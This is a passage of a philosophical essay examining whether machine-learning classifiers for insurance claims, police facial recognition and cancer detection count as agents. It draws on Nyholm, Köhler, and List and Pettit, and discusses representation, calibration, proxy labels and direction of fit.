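# Whether systems that decide insurance claims, flag faces or diagnose cancer are agents

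## What the systems do and what an agent is

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a case to a category. Insurers use classifiers to sort claims, police forces use them to pick wanted faces out of a crowd, and hospitals use them to mark scans that may show cancer. Most of these programs are made by machine learning, in which a training procedure derives the sorting rule from examples rather than a person writing it by hand. Mistakes can lead to a denied payment, a night in custody or a late diagnosis, so it matters who answers for them. That depends partly on what kind of thing a classifier is. People answer differently for what they do with a hammer than for what a colleague does, because a colleague is an agent, someone who acts, and a hammer is not.

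Köhler (2020) observes in *Instrumental Robots* that the philosophical debate about machines and responsibility has mostly concerned self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. His paper, a reply to the philosopher Sven Nyholm, adds game-playing and trading programs to the examples and assumes that all of these are agents. He also remarks, in a parenthesis, that not every program running on a machine learning algorithm is plausibly an agent. This leaves open whether a system that scores insurance claims or detects cancer is one.

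### From input to effect

Suppose an insurer receives a claim for a knee operation. A program takes the entries on the form (diagnosis, procedure, price, the patient's earlier claims) and returns a number, say 0.83, which the insurer treats as the probability that the policy does not cover the claim. The insurer has set the program to mark anything above 0.75 for denial, so it marks this claim. A doctor on the insurer's staff may then open the file, or a second program may send the denial letter.

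Suppose a hospital runs a breast scan through a detection program. The input is the brightness of each pixel. The program gives each region of the image a score. If a score passes the threshold set by the hospital, the program outlines that region and labels it suspicious. A radiologist looks at the outline and agrees or disagrees.

*MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the log of live facial recognition kept by London's Metropolitan Police, records a six-hour deployment on the High Street in Ilford on 6 January. *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026), by barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, explains that the software in such an operation turns each passing face into numerical values and compares these with the values for people on a watchlist. At Ilford the watchlist had 16,843 entries and the cameras captured an estimated 18,285 faces. If the software compared every face with every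 entry, it made about 308 million comparisons. With the minimum threshold at 0.64, it raised twelve alerts, and the police confirmed all twelve as correct. Officers responded to the alerts in different ways, arresting seven people, dealing with two in some other way and taking no action over three.

In all three cases, a learned function with adjustable numbers *w* turns an input *x* into a score, *s* = *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*). The program then compares *s* with a threshold *t* and puts out a label, a flag or an alert. The output is positive when *s* > *t*. Somebody has to choose *t*, usually by weighing missed cases against false alarms. The formula ends at the output, and a person or another program has to carry out what follows, such as the letter, the arrest or the biopsy.

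Different systems' scores measure different things. The insurer's 0.83 is supposed to be a probability. A face-matching score measures how similar two sets of numbers are, so 0.64 does not necessarily mean a 64 per cent chance that the faces belong to one person. Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices* reports that the handheld version of the London police's software returns the highest-ranked match above the threshold for a trained officer to assess, and that a potential match does not by itself establish identity.

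Still, people can act on a wrong output before anybody catches it. Live facial recognition matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Police officers in central London stopped him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints, according to *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* by the law firm CMS. The officers' threat was plainly an action, and the question for a theory of agency is whether the software's match was an action in the same sense.

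### Training and use

A classifier is first trained and then used, and it is easy to confuse what happens in one phase with what happens in the other. In training, developers collect labelled examples, such as old claims with the staff's decisions, scans with biopsy results, and pairs of photographs marked as showing the same person or not. A training program runs the function on an example, measures how far the score is from the label, and adjusts the numbers in *w* slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the average error across the examples stops falling or the developers are satisfied.

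Then the developers usually freeze *w* and deploy the function. After that, a wrong denial does not change the program. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, describes such a system, a document classifier that cannot adjust itself while it is running, although its operators periodically update its thresholds with batches of checked data. Other systems continue to learn while in use, such as Bent's example of an industrial quality-control system that adapts to new variations in the product.

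Training bears on agency because it looks a good deal like the pursuit of a goal. It has a target (low error), a measure of the distance from that target, and a correction whenever the distance is too great. The frozen function does none of this. Someone who says a cancer detector "is trying to be accurate" may well be fairly describing the training that produced it, which happened months before the scan in question existed.

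### Action, belief and desire

Philosophers usually start from the work of Donald Davidson, who published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, summarises Davidson as holding that behaviour is an action only if the agent does it intentionally and for reasons, and only if the right beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the example of a person whose desire for coffee and belief that there is coffee in a cup together cause her to reach for it.

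The words "in the right way" exclude accidents caused by a desire. If the same woman wants the coffee so badly that her hand shakes and knocks the cup over, her desire caused the spill, but she did not spill the coffee on purpose. Davidson at first thought that talk of intentions came down to talk of beliefs and desires. Later he treated an intention as a separate state, and on this view intentions help guide what a person goes on to do. Köhler builds on this tradition in his broad definition of agents as systems whose behaviour one can correctly describe as intentional.

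So a classifier can act only if it can have something like beliefs and desires. Functionalism, a theory of mind, leaves open whether it can. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role: what typically produces it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it typically produces. Köhler's example is the belief that there is a beer in the fridge. Seeing the beer there typically produces the belief, and together with the goal of having a beer, the belief typically leads to a walk to the fridge. Anything with a state that plays this role has the belief, whatever it is made of, much as a clock may run on a spring or a quartz crystal.

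Köhler follows Nyholm in assuming functionalism without arguing for it, so his conclusions are only as secure as that assumption. Longin takes the same definition of action from Davidson but adds that a system has beliefs only if its states are about things in virtue of the system itself. A map is about a city only because a mapmaker made it so, and Longin thinks the same is true of the representations in present computer systems. On this stricter view, no current AI system acts. His argument seems weaker for learned systems than for hand-written ones, since no developer composed the numerical code that a face matcher assigns to a given face, but functionalists still cannot dismiss his requirement without argument.

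Being an agent also requires much less than being fit for blame. A dog that pulls a roast off the kitchen table is acting, because it wants the meat, has noticed where it is, and jumps. Its owner may shout at it, but nobody thinks the dog has wronged the guests, as a man who took the roast would have. Köhler calls the man a moral agent and the dog a minimal agent, meaning one that lacks the capacities needed for moral responsibility. Small children are minimal agents too. Köhler doesn't say which capacities these are, because philosophers disagree about them, but he assumes, like most writers on the subject, that current AI lacks some of them. On that assumption, a claims classifier that turned out to be an agent would be at most a minimal one, and so not morally responsible for its decisions.

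Philosophers also distinguish theoretical reasoning, which is about what is the case and ends in a belief, from practical reasoning, which is about what to do and ends in an intention or an action. Somebody at a party who checks the timetable, remembers that it is Sunday and concludes that the last train leaves at 11.40 has reasoned theoretically. If she then considers the walk to the station and how much she would mind a taxi fare, and decides to leave at eleven, she has reasoned practically. Her belief about the train does not lead her to leave unless she also wants to be home. "This region is probably malignant" looks like the conclusion of theoretical reasoning, and "call the patient back for a biopsy" looks like the conclusion of practical reasoning, although a program can print either sentence.

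### "Agent" in computing

Computer scientists use the word "agent" much more broadly. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A percept is what the sensors take in at a given moment, and a function from sequences of percepts to actions completely describes the agent's behaviour. Classifiers fit this definition easily. The chapter's table of examples includes a medical diagnosis system and a program that categorises satellite images, whose listed actuator is the display of a category. If displaying a label is an action, every classifier acts. Course slides by Tinelli (2018), based on Russell's notes, also list thermostats as agents.

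Russell and Norvig describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". They point out that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display a 4 after the keystrokes for two plus two, but that this would not help anyone understand the calculator. The textbook label therefore does not settle whether a classifier acts in Davidson's sense, and it was not meant to.

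A newer usage is narrower than both the textbook's and the philosophers'. In 2025 and 2026 "AI agent" has mostly meant a language model that plans, calls tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, and works through a task in many steps, which excludes thermostats and dogs. Writers who try to define this usage more precisely tend to exclude classifiers too. Bent sets three minimum requirements: a lasting effect on the environment, goals that the system pursues through planning over several steps, and a record of the state of things that persists between interactions. She concludes that basic classification systems don't meet them. Her document classifier fits a little awkwardly with this, because she offers it as the lowest grade of learning in systems that have already met the minimum. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements and allows that a system without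 one of them may still react or optimize, but not as an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer a profile of seven capacities, including representation, goal-directedness, planning and learning, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. They note that people do not typically consider image recognition systems agents, because such systems take no action beyond predicting and categorising.

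These verdicts do not by themselves answer the philosophical question. Bent deliberately coins "agenticness" to use instead of "agency", so as not to address the capacity to act intentionally. Chai and Railton's reason brings us back to the satellite program. They and the textbook could agree on every fact about an image classifier, but they differ over whether outputting a label counts as doing something.

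### The question in parts

Longin's paper is a useful warning against trying to settle this with one definition. No AI system met his strict definition, and all of them met his loose one, which asks only that a system be distinct from its surroundings, be itself a source of changes in them, and follow some goal or norm. Neither definition distinguishes a humanoid robot from diagnostic software, so he proposes a scale. The loose definition also admits classifiers too easily. Longin counts minimising error as one of the goals that satisfy it, but an ordinary classifier does that only during training, which is over by the time anyone's claim or scan arrives.

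Köhler's approach is more useful because it breaks agency into components. A system is an agent if it represents how things are, has states that specify how things are to be, and intervenes when the two do not match. We can check a classifier for each component separately, and it may have one but lack another. But we need to say each time which system we mean. "The classifier" can refer to the frozen function, which outputs only a score; to the function together with its threshold, which outputs a flag; or to a larger arrangement in which the flag triggers a denial letter with no human in between. The larger arrangement may have a component that the function lacks.

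We can then ask four questions about each of the three systems. Does anything in it represent the current state of the case? Does anything in it specify how things should be? Does it work out what to do, or only what is true? And when things are not as they should be, does the system act to correct them, or does someone else?

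## Nyholm and Köhler on calling AI systems agents

These questions come from two papers in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. In the earlier one, *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), Sven Nyholm, then at Eindhoven University of Technology, asked what kinds of agency it makes sense to attribute to automated cars and military robots. (The paper appeared online in 2017 and in print in 2018, so other writers usually date it 2018.) Köhler replied in 2020. He accepts most of what Nyholm says about agency but rejects the conclusions Nyholm draws from it about responsibility. Nyholm thinks people and these machines act together, while Köhler thinks people use the machines as instruments.

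Nyholm and Köhler agree about much, but they approach agency differently. Nyholm sorts agents by what they can do, whereas Köhler asks what states a system must contain to be an agent at all.

### Functions before intentions

Nyholm begins by complaining that ethicists who write about automated machines tend to assume, "without much argument", that the machines are agents. He cites Robert Sparrow, who writes of weapons that choose their own targets, and Mark Coeckelbergh, who says that a person using an automated car transfers all agency to the machine. This assumption easily leads to the worry that nobody is responsible when such a machine kills someone.

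Nyholm points out that unpredictability alone would not justify this worry. If somebody uses equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, and she knows it is dangerous, we can hold her responsible for the harm it causes, no matter how unpredictable that harm is. A machine could raise a special difficulty about human responsibility only if it were an agent in some non-trivial sense. So he asks what sort of agent, if any, it is.

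Nyholm thinks it better to ask first what functions robots can perform, such as pursuing a goal, keeping to rules or giving up control. He says he has no principled disagreement with starting from intentions, as Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe did, and asking under what descriptions a machine's apparent actions are intentional. Starting with functions is sensible because an engineer can test whether a car stops at red lights and lets its driver take the wheel. To find out whether the car intends to stop, we would first have to decide what an intention is, which philosophers have argued about since at least the 1950s.

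Still, this puts off only some of the difficulty, because Nyholm's list of functions includes pursuing goals and using representations, and whether a classifier does either is nearly as contentious as whether it has intentions.

### Four kinds of agency

The simplest agent in the scheme is a robot that Nyholm borrows from Philip Pettit, a philosopher who writes about whether groups can act. The robot moves around a room looking for objects with a certain shape. When it finds one, it moves the object in a certain way, for instance into a bucket. Otherwise it keeps looking. The robot has *domain-specific basic agency*, which Nyholm defines as pursuing goals on the basis of representations within certain limited domains. He limits the definition to certain domains because the robot may be useless at everything else. Under this definition, a cancer detector could still be an agent even if it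 reads only breast scans.

An agent with *domain-specific principled agency* pursues its goals under rules that forbid some ways of reaching them. For example, a footballer wants to get the ball into the net, but she doesn't pick it up and carry it there.

If a referee on the pitch can stop the player, she exercises what Nyholm calls *domain-specific supervised and deferential principled agency*, which Köhler shortens to "supervised agency". The agent pursues a goal under rules while an authority watches and can stop the agent or take control. Nyholm also gives the example of a small child who rakes leaves because a parent told her to, while the parent watches to make sure she does it properly.

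*Domain-specific responsible agency* requires an agent to follow rules, and also to be able to understand criticism of its actions and defend or change them in the light of principles. If the referee sends the footballer off, she has to go. But if a teammate tells her that her tackle was reckless, she can defend it by appealing to a principle that the teammate also accepts. Nyholm says this puts the two players on a more equal footing, since they owe each other justifications and can't simply give each other orders. He doesn't claim that his list is complete, and he expects that Kantians would want to add an agent who acts on principles she has chosen because she thinks they could be laws for everybody.

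Nyholm grants automated cars basic, principled and supervised agency. A car uses its sensors and an internal model of its surroundings to reach a destination, which is enough for basic agency. Its agency is principled because its makers program it to keep strictly to the traffic rules. It is supervised because somebody always has authority over the car, either the person in the seat, who can take over some or all of the driving, or the engineers, who monitor its performance and update its software. Nyholm denies the car responsible agency because it cannot discuss the reasons for and against what it did. On his account, a small child has much the same kinds of agency, but she can act in many more domains and sometimes acts on her own initiative, which the car never does.

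Nyholm defines supervision broadly. If engineers who update a car's software are supervising the car, then somebody supervises practically every classifier in use, because somebody can switch it off, retrain it or change its threshold. But supervised agency is a way of pursuing a goal, and supervision can't supply the goal. A cook watching a pan of milk can take it off the heat at any moment, but that doesn't make the pan a supervised agent. So a hospital that closely supervises its detection program hasn't shown that the program is any kind of agent. That depends on whether the program has basic agency.

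### The conditions Köhler takes from List and Pettit

Köhler takes Nyholm to share his functionalism, but they use the idea slightly differently. In Nyholm's earlier paper, functions are things a system can do, whereas Köhler's functionalism is a theory of what mental states are. It therefore commits Köhler to claims about what goes on inside the system as well as what the system does.

For a functionalist, behaviour is intentional if the system has states that play the causal role of intentions. A system plausibly has such states, Köhler says, if it meets three conditions from *Group Agency* (2011), a book by Christian List and the same Philip Pettit:

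1. It has representational states, which depict how things are in its environment.
2. It has motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be in its environment.
3. It can process both kinds of state in such a way that it intervenes suitably whenever the environment fails to match what a motivational state specifies.

List and Pettit argued that bodies such as companies and states can be agents, which helps explain why their conditions don't refer to brains or feelings. Pettit's robot easily meets these conditions. Something in it registers that an object of the right shape is in the corner, something in it specifies that such objects are to be in the bucket, and as long as one is in the corner, the robot goes and gets it. Both accounts take their simplest agent from Pettit, and they hardly differ on agents this simple.

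The three conditions never mention intentions, so one might still ask whether a system that meets them must have any. Someone who agrees with the later Davidson that an intention is a separate state might want to find a further state in the robot, one that determines which object it fetches first and then guides it across the room. Köhler says only that a system that meets the conditions "plausibly" has states that play the role of intentions, and he declines to argue for any particular view of what that role requires.

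Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the issue because their characterisation of AI agency does not require mental states analogous to human ones. Köhler's conditions don't require a system to resemble a human being either, but they do require it to have mental states of some sort. If a classifier has no motivational state, it isn't an agent on his account, however useful the label might be to a regulator.

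### AlphaGo Zero, condition by condition

Köhler's detailed example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. He thinks it likely meets all three conditions, "at least after a suitable learning period". The qualification makes sense because the program has not yet learned how to win before training.

He first argues that the program has representations. Some of its states represent the position on the board, and others represent which moves would lead to victory from that position. His evidence is how these states behave. When the program receives a new position, it updates its representation of the board. That representation then combines with what the program has learned about winning at Go in general to produce a representation of how to win from the new position. Functionalists require nothing more for a state to count as a representation.

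According to Köhler, the program's motivational state is the goal of getting the board into a position in which it has won. His evidence is that the program tends to make moves that lead to victory, given how it processes the position. He characterises a motivational state mainly by the outputs it produces in combination with particular representations. A second program that had the same knowledge of Go and used it to lose as quickly as possible would represent the board in the same way but have a different goal.

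He regards the last condition as the clearest of the three. The position on the board is not yet a win, so the program makes a move. The opponent replies, the new position is still not a win, and the program moves again, until somebody wins.

Köhler's argument is persuasive for Go, but it uses the program's tendency to make winning moves as evidence both that the program has the goal of winning and that it intervenes when that goal is unmet. The same fact can support both conditions in Go because each move the program outputs also changes the board. Other programs produce outputs that change very little, so for them the two conditions need separate evidence.

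AlphaGo Zero also differs from a classifier once training is over. Even if developers freeze the program completely, it still works towards a win in every game it plays, whereas a frozen cancer detector no longer reduces its error.

### What Köhler grants and what he leaves out

Köhler "simply grants" that the systems in his examples are agents, and the conditions he then gives are not meant as a proof. They explain what he means by "agent" and why someone might apply the word to these systems. He notes that Michael Robillard dissents in a 2018 article called "No Such Thing as Killer Robots". He also mentions that one could reach the same result without functionalism, by using an interpretative theory of mind such as Daniel Dennett's. On such a theory, roughly, a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it is a good way to predict what it does. Köhler says that exactly what it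 takes to attribute mental states to a machine correctly is a very important and underexplored question.

It was reasonable to grant the point in a reply, because Nyholm had already accepted that cars and military robots are agents of some kind. The disagreement was about what this implies for the people who use them.

But it means that one cannot cite the paper as showing that machine learning systems are agents. Köhler considers only the machine learning programs that are plausibly agents, and he doesn't say how to tell these from the rest. Neither he nor Nyholm examines a classifier in detail. In a footnote, Köhler says he left the range of applications vague on purpose, to keep the argument as general as possible, and he invites sceptical readers to take it as covering only the applications that Nyholm discusses, cars and weapons.

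### What the two have written since

Both philosophers have returned to these matters, and Köhler's later work bears directly on his conditions. In *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, Köhler (2023) asks whether we could decide that robots matter morally without first settling whether they have minds, and he is pessimistic that we could. He still calls robots "artificial agents", but he says that whether an entity has a mental life raises extremely controversial questions, and he describes a rival to functionalism on which robots might well not have one.

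The rival is called teleo-functionalism, and it makes a state's history matter as well as its causal role. On this view humans have mental states because evolution selected those states. Data, the android in *Star Trek*, behaves much as a human being would, but he has no such ancestry and so would have no mental states at all. Köhler doesn't endorse teleo-functionalism. He uses it to show how much hangs on the choice of a theory of mind, and his own earlier definition of an agent is a case in point. If an agent must have mental states, and if mental states need an evolutionary history, then AlphaGo Zero could have all the right causal machinery and still not be an agent. (A teleo-functionalist might perhaps reply that training is a kind of selection too, since the numbers in a trained network are there because they worked.)

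The 2023 paper also retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. Suppose someone lists every possible input in a person's life, with the person's response to each, and stores the list on a chip that controls an artificial body. The body behaves just as the person would. Köhler thinks it clearly has no mind, and functionalists agree, because nothing inside it is organised the way the person's mind is.

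By the same reasoning, a Go program that consisted of an immense list of positions, with a winning move beside each, would tend to win without having the goal of winning. So the tendency to win, which the AlphaGo Zero example mostly relied on, is good evidence of a motivational state but doesn't establish one without some support from how the program works inside. The same is true of a classifier's tendency to be right.

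In *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering* (2022), Köhler and Johannes Himmelreich treat the dispute about responsibility gaps as partly a dispute about concepts, and they say agency is one of the concepts people in this debate have examined. They recommend choosing between rival versions of a concept by asking why it matters to us. If they are right, whether a face matcher is an agent may depend partly on which notion of agency we have most use for, as well as on facts about the software.

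According to *Humans and Robots*, Durt's (2022) review of Nyholm's 2020 book on human-robot interaction, Nyholm holds that humans and robots are capable of different kinds of agency and that a robot's inner life is "robotic in nature". Durt complains that the book's definitions are vague, that it leaves the relation between robots and AI unclear, and that it does not discuss borderline cases such as chatbots. A reader interested in software that has no body and only sorts things would have the same complaint.

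The abstract of Nyholm's later talk, *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, is more helpful. In it, he observes that Stuart Russell and Luciano Floridi both define artificial intelligence in terms of agency, and he argues for a definition that leaves open whether AI technologies are agents in any significant sense. This is compatible with what he said about cars. Under such a definition, the fact that a hospital uses AI does not by itself imply that it uses an artificial agent.

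Nyholm's work addresses diagnosis through questions of responsibility. *Research Group Sven Nyholm*, a page on the website of MCML, the Munich machine learning centre to which he now belongs, lists a 2023 article he wrote with Lang and Blumenthal-Barby on responsibility gaps and "black box" AI in healthcare. A film about his research, introduced in MCML's *What Is Intelligence* (2025), raises the question of who deserves blame or praise when AI diagnoses a disease. One can ask this whether or not the diagnostic system is an agent.

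### From "easy to satisfy" to "satisfied"

Köhler concludes that current AI systems are agents because they likely meet List and Pettit's conditions, "especially given how easy it is to satisfy them". Even Pettit's robot, which recognises one shape and puts blocks in a bucket, satisfies them. But a system can be very good at one thing and still fail an easy test of something else. A good cancer detector picks out patterns that most people would miss. If the robot is nevertheless the better candidate for agency, that is because it acts on what it recognises.

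The hospital's detection program, in its frozen state, might well meet the representational condition. It has internal states that vary with the scan and affect the label it produces, but this alone doesn't show that they represent a tumour.

It is much more doubtful that the program intervenes. It draws an outline on a screen, which changes neither the tumour nor the patient. Its output for one scan also has no effect on which scan the hospital sends next. The detector stops when it finds nothing in a scan, whereas Pettit's robot, finding nothing in one part of the room, moves on to another.

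Someone who wants to count the detector as an agent can reply that the screen is also part of the environment. Perhaps the program's specification is that every suspicious region has an outline around it. When a scan arrives with a suspicious region and no outline, the environment doesn't match the specification, and the program intervenes by drawing the outline.

This reply has two difficulties. The first concerns the word "whenever" in List and Pettit's condition. If the robot's grip slips and the block falls out of the bucket, the robot will eventually find it and pick it up again. But if a display fault wipes the outline off the screen, an ordinary detector does nothing, because it doesn't take the screen as an input. A developer could add a routine that checks the display and redraws missing outlines, and that routine would slightly strengthen the case for agency.

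The other difficulty is that the reply works for too many programs. Any program maps inputs to outputs, and we can always say that it "requires" each input to have the right output beside it and "intervenes" by printing one. On that reading, nearly every machine learning program that functions properly would be an agent, and Köhler's remark that not every such program is plausibly an agent would exclude almost none of them. He must have a stricter reading of the conditions in mind, though he doesn't spell it out, presumably one on which the environment includes more than the program's own answer.

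If we doubt that a system intervenes in the world, we also have reason to doubt that it has motivation. Köhler identifies motivational states mainly by the outputs they produce together with representations, so if a system's outputs don't work towards any state of affairs, we have little reason to suppose that it has a motivational state. We might still find one by examining how the program computes its scores, or decide that a goal its developers had in training somehow carries over. But we can't argue directly from outputs to motivation, as we could with Go, where winning moves suggested a motivation to win.

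AlphaGo Zero contains something very like a classifier. Its central neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Taken alone, that network is like the cancer detector, since it returns numbers but doesn't play a move. The rest of the program uses those numbers to search through possible continuations and pick a move, plays it, and takes in the resulting position. When Köhler says that AlphaGo Zero is likely an agent, he means the network and the rest of the program together.

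His other examples are built the same way. A trading program forecasts prices and also places orders. In a footnote, he says that the same questions about responsibility can arise even for cars that can only correct their lane or stop automatically. An automatic braking system is close to being a classifier attached to a brake. A camera feeds a program that scores whatever is in front of the car, and the car stops if the score is above some threshold. If someone disconnected the brake, the program would score pedestrians exactly as before, but the car would keep driving.

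## Whether a classifier represents the world and has a goal

A pedestrian detector's scores seem to describe what is in front of the car, whether or not the detector is connected to the brakes. Köhler's conditions require that such states really represent something and that another state in the program works as a goal. A frozen classifier more plausibly represents something than has a goal, but it is surprisingly hard to say what its score represents.

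### What a score of 0.10 depicts

Suppose the hospital's detection program gives a woman's breast scan a score of 0.10. A radiologist will probably take this to mean she has a one in ten chance of having cancer. But the program received only the brightness of the pixels, and training adjusted it only to match labels. So one could also say the score describes how closely the picture resembles pictures that people labelled as cancer.

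It helps to see why anyone would read the number as a probability at all. Developers often measure error in training with a quantity called log loss. If *s* is the score, the loss is −log *s* when the label is "cancer" and −log(1 − *s*) when it is "no cancer", so a confident wrong score costs a great deal. Now take a group of training scans that the function cannot tell apart, and let *q* be the fraction of them with the label "cancer". The function has to give them all the same score, and their average loss is

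*L*(*s*) = −*q* log *s* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*).

The slope of this curve is −*q*/*s* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*), which is zero when *s* = *q*. Training therefore pushes the score towards the fraction of similar scans that have the label. If training works perfectly, a score of 0.10 means that one in ten of the training scans that the function treats as similar to this one were labelled "cancer". The score describes those labels and doesn't directly describe this woman.

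A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match the frequencies among the people it scores, so that about one in ten patients who get 0.10 have cancer. The radiologist can read a calibrated score as a probability, but calibration is a weak property. If one woman in a hundred at a clinic has cancer, a program that ignores the pixels and gives every scan 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, even though its score doesn't represent anything about a particular woman.

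Calibration is also easy to lose. Suppose half of the training scans showed cancer, because the developers wanted plenty of examples, but only one woman in a hundred has it at the hospital that uses the program. If cancers and healthy tissue look the same in both places, a score of 0.10 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 in the training collection but 1 to 891 at the hospital, or a chance of about 0.1 per cent. The hospital can correct for this by rescaling the scores. Still, the function does the same thing with the same pixels in both places, and only the surrounding population determines whether 0.10 is a good estimate of a woman's chances. This favours the view that the score depicts the picture.

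The labels cause a different problem when they are *proxy labels*, which record something easier to observe than what the deployer cares about. The insurer wants to know whether the policy covers a claim, but its old files record what the staff decided. If the staff used to reject valid claims for a certain knee operation because the form was confusing, the program will correctly predict that they would have rejected similar claims, and will give those claims high scores. A score of 0.83 estimates the chance that the staff would have denied the claim, but the insurer will read it as the chance that the policy does not cover the claim. Biopsy results are better labels, but only women whose doctors ordered a biopsy have them. If the developers label everyone else "no cancer", a tumour that every doctor missed goes into the training data as healthy tissue.

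Even with good labels, a program can get the right answer from the wrong part of the picture. John Zech and colleagues (2018) documented this in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where about 34 per cent of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1 per cent did. A network could identify an image's source more than 99.9 per cent of the time, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner. Knowing the source is enough to guess fairly well whether a patient has pneumonia, without looking at the lungs.

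On new images from the same two places, the network ranked an image with pneumonia above one without it about 93 per cent of the time. Sorting the images by hospital alone would have achieved 86 per cent. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the network's figure fell to about 82 per cent. The network may have relied on the hospital when it scored pneumonia, since it had that information and training would have strongly rewarded using it. The drop in Indiana does not prove this, because Indiana's patients and machines differ in other ways too.

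The basic check for this problem is to test a program on images from places that supplied no training data, as Zech and colleagues did. This can expose only shortcuts that work differently in the new place. If technicians everywhere use a portable machine for the sickest patients, a network can recognise the machine instead of the disease, and a test at another hospital will not reveal it. Developers can also edit a feature out of the image and see whether the score changes, but they have to suspect that feature first.

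These failures bear on whether the score represents anything. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) discusses William Ramsey's argument that a state does not represent something merely because it responds to it reliably. Our immune system responds reliably to infections, but we wouldn't say its function is to represent them. Several philosophers think Ramsey is too strict, and Ward takes no side. If Ramsey is right, a cancer detector's accuracy is not enough to show that its score represents cancer.

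To represent the world, a classifier might need what Tyler Burge calls perceptual constancy. When a friend walks towards us, her image on the retina grows, but we still see her as the same size. By this standard, there would be decent reason to say that a detector represents tumours if its scores changed when a tumour grew but stayed the same when the hospital bought a new scanner. The case would be much weaker for a detector that reacts to metal tokens. The answer may therefore differ between classifiers, and testing a program on varied images is partly a way of finding out what it represents.

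A representation has to be capable of being wrong, which is a problem for the simpler view that every score represents only a resemblance between pictures. If a tumour looks exactly like healthy tissue, a very low score describes the resemblance correctly. On this view the program made no error, though a radiologist who relied on the score would say it did.

### Patterns of behaviour and internal states

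Philosophers disagree about how much a classifier's internal workings matter to whether it represents the world and has a goal. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea contrasts two approaches. Instrumentalists, who often follow Dennett, think a system represents things if it displays the right pattern of behaviour. Realists think it must contain real internal representations and calculate with them. An instrumentalist would study which scans get which scores, while a realist would also want to look inside the program for the states that produce those scores.

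Shea argues that instrumentalism already requires coherence, whereas realists have to add it as a further requirement. For an instrumentalist, a pattern of behaviour supports talk of beliefs and goals only if it is somewhat coherent. A realist could find a real goal in one part of a system and a contrary goal in another, so that one output undoes what another achieves. Shea's example is a person at a buffet who wants to eat a lot and also wants her friends to think well of her. Unless she weighs these wants in a fairly stable way, she will probably satisfy neither. Shea allows that people are often incoherent, but he claims that having better mechanisms for keeping one's purposes coherent is one way of being more of an agent.

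A claims classifier with a fixed threshold always gives the same claim the same result, and it has no competing goals to weigh. On Shea's account, a system has more need of coherence mechanisms as its ways of choosing behaviour become more complex, and this classifier does hardly any choosing. Its consistency, like a ruler's, is therefore not much evidence of a purpose.

Coherence is more useful for working out what the scores represent, although Shea is mainly concerned with goals. Suppose a program scores two views of the same breast separately and returns 0.02 and 0.40. These scores conflict if both are about the woman's chance of having cancer, but not if each is only about its own picture. A function that handles one picture at a time cannot detect or resolve such a conflict. We would have more reason to say that a program represents the patient if it compared the views and revised its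 estimate.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, attribute an intermediate position to the philosopher Frances Egan, who is a realist about the internal states that carry representations but a pragmatist about their content. She denies that any substantive relation between a state and the world fixes exactly what the state is about. This position suits classifiers rather well. The numbers in the program's memory are real, and an engineer can measure them, but whether 0.10 is about cancer or about a picture might depend on whether a doctor or an engineer is using the description.

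A functionalist like Köhler would settle the matter by looking at the score's role in the system, which is very limited. The belief that there is a beer in the fridge can lead to different behaviour depending on whether it combines with a wish to drink the beer or to hide it from a guest, whereas the score is only compared with a threshold. It seems fair to grant the detector a representational state in Köhler's undemanding sense, though we can be more confident that this state is about the image than about the woman.

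### Direction of fit

To look for a goal, we need a way to tell a goal from a description. Philosophers usually draw the distinction with an example from Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that when a list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's, a difference known as *direction of fit*.

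The philosopher Michael Smith tried to distinguish beliefs from desires by how they respond to perception. On his account, a belief that it is dry tends to go away when the person has a perception with the content that it is not dry. A desire that it be dry tends to survive that perception and disposes her to make things dry. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object that an experienced driver on a hot road often sees what looks like a puddle and has no tendency to stop believing the road is dry. Requiring that the driver take the puddle to be real would use the notion of belief to explain belief. Some desires also fail Smith's test. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win, but stops wanting it as soon as the team starts losing.

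These are good objections to defining belief and desire by direction of fit. Direction of fit can still be a rough guide to whether a state is more like a belief or a desire, and the score is a fairly easy case. If the program gives a scan 0.83 and a biopsy finds no cancer, the error is in the score, not the patient. The score therefore has the same standard of correctness as a belief or the detective's list. But it isn't revised in light of evidence as a belief would be. The detective would cross out the mistaken item, while the frozen program never receives the biopsy result and would give the same scan 0.83 again.

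The score does not dispose the program to give the patient cancer, so any goal the program has must lie elsewhere. The plausible places to look are the loss that training minimised, the threshold, and the purpose of whoever deployed the program.

### The loss minimised in training

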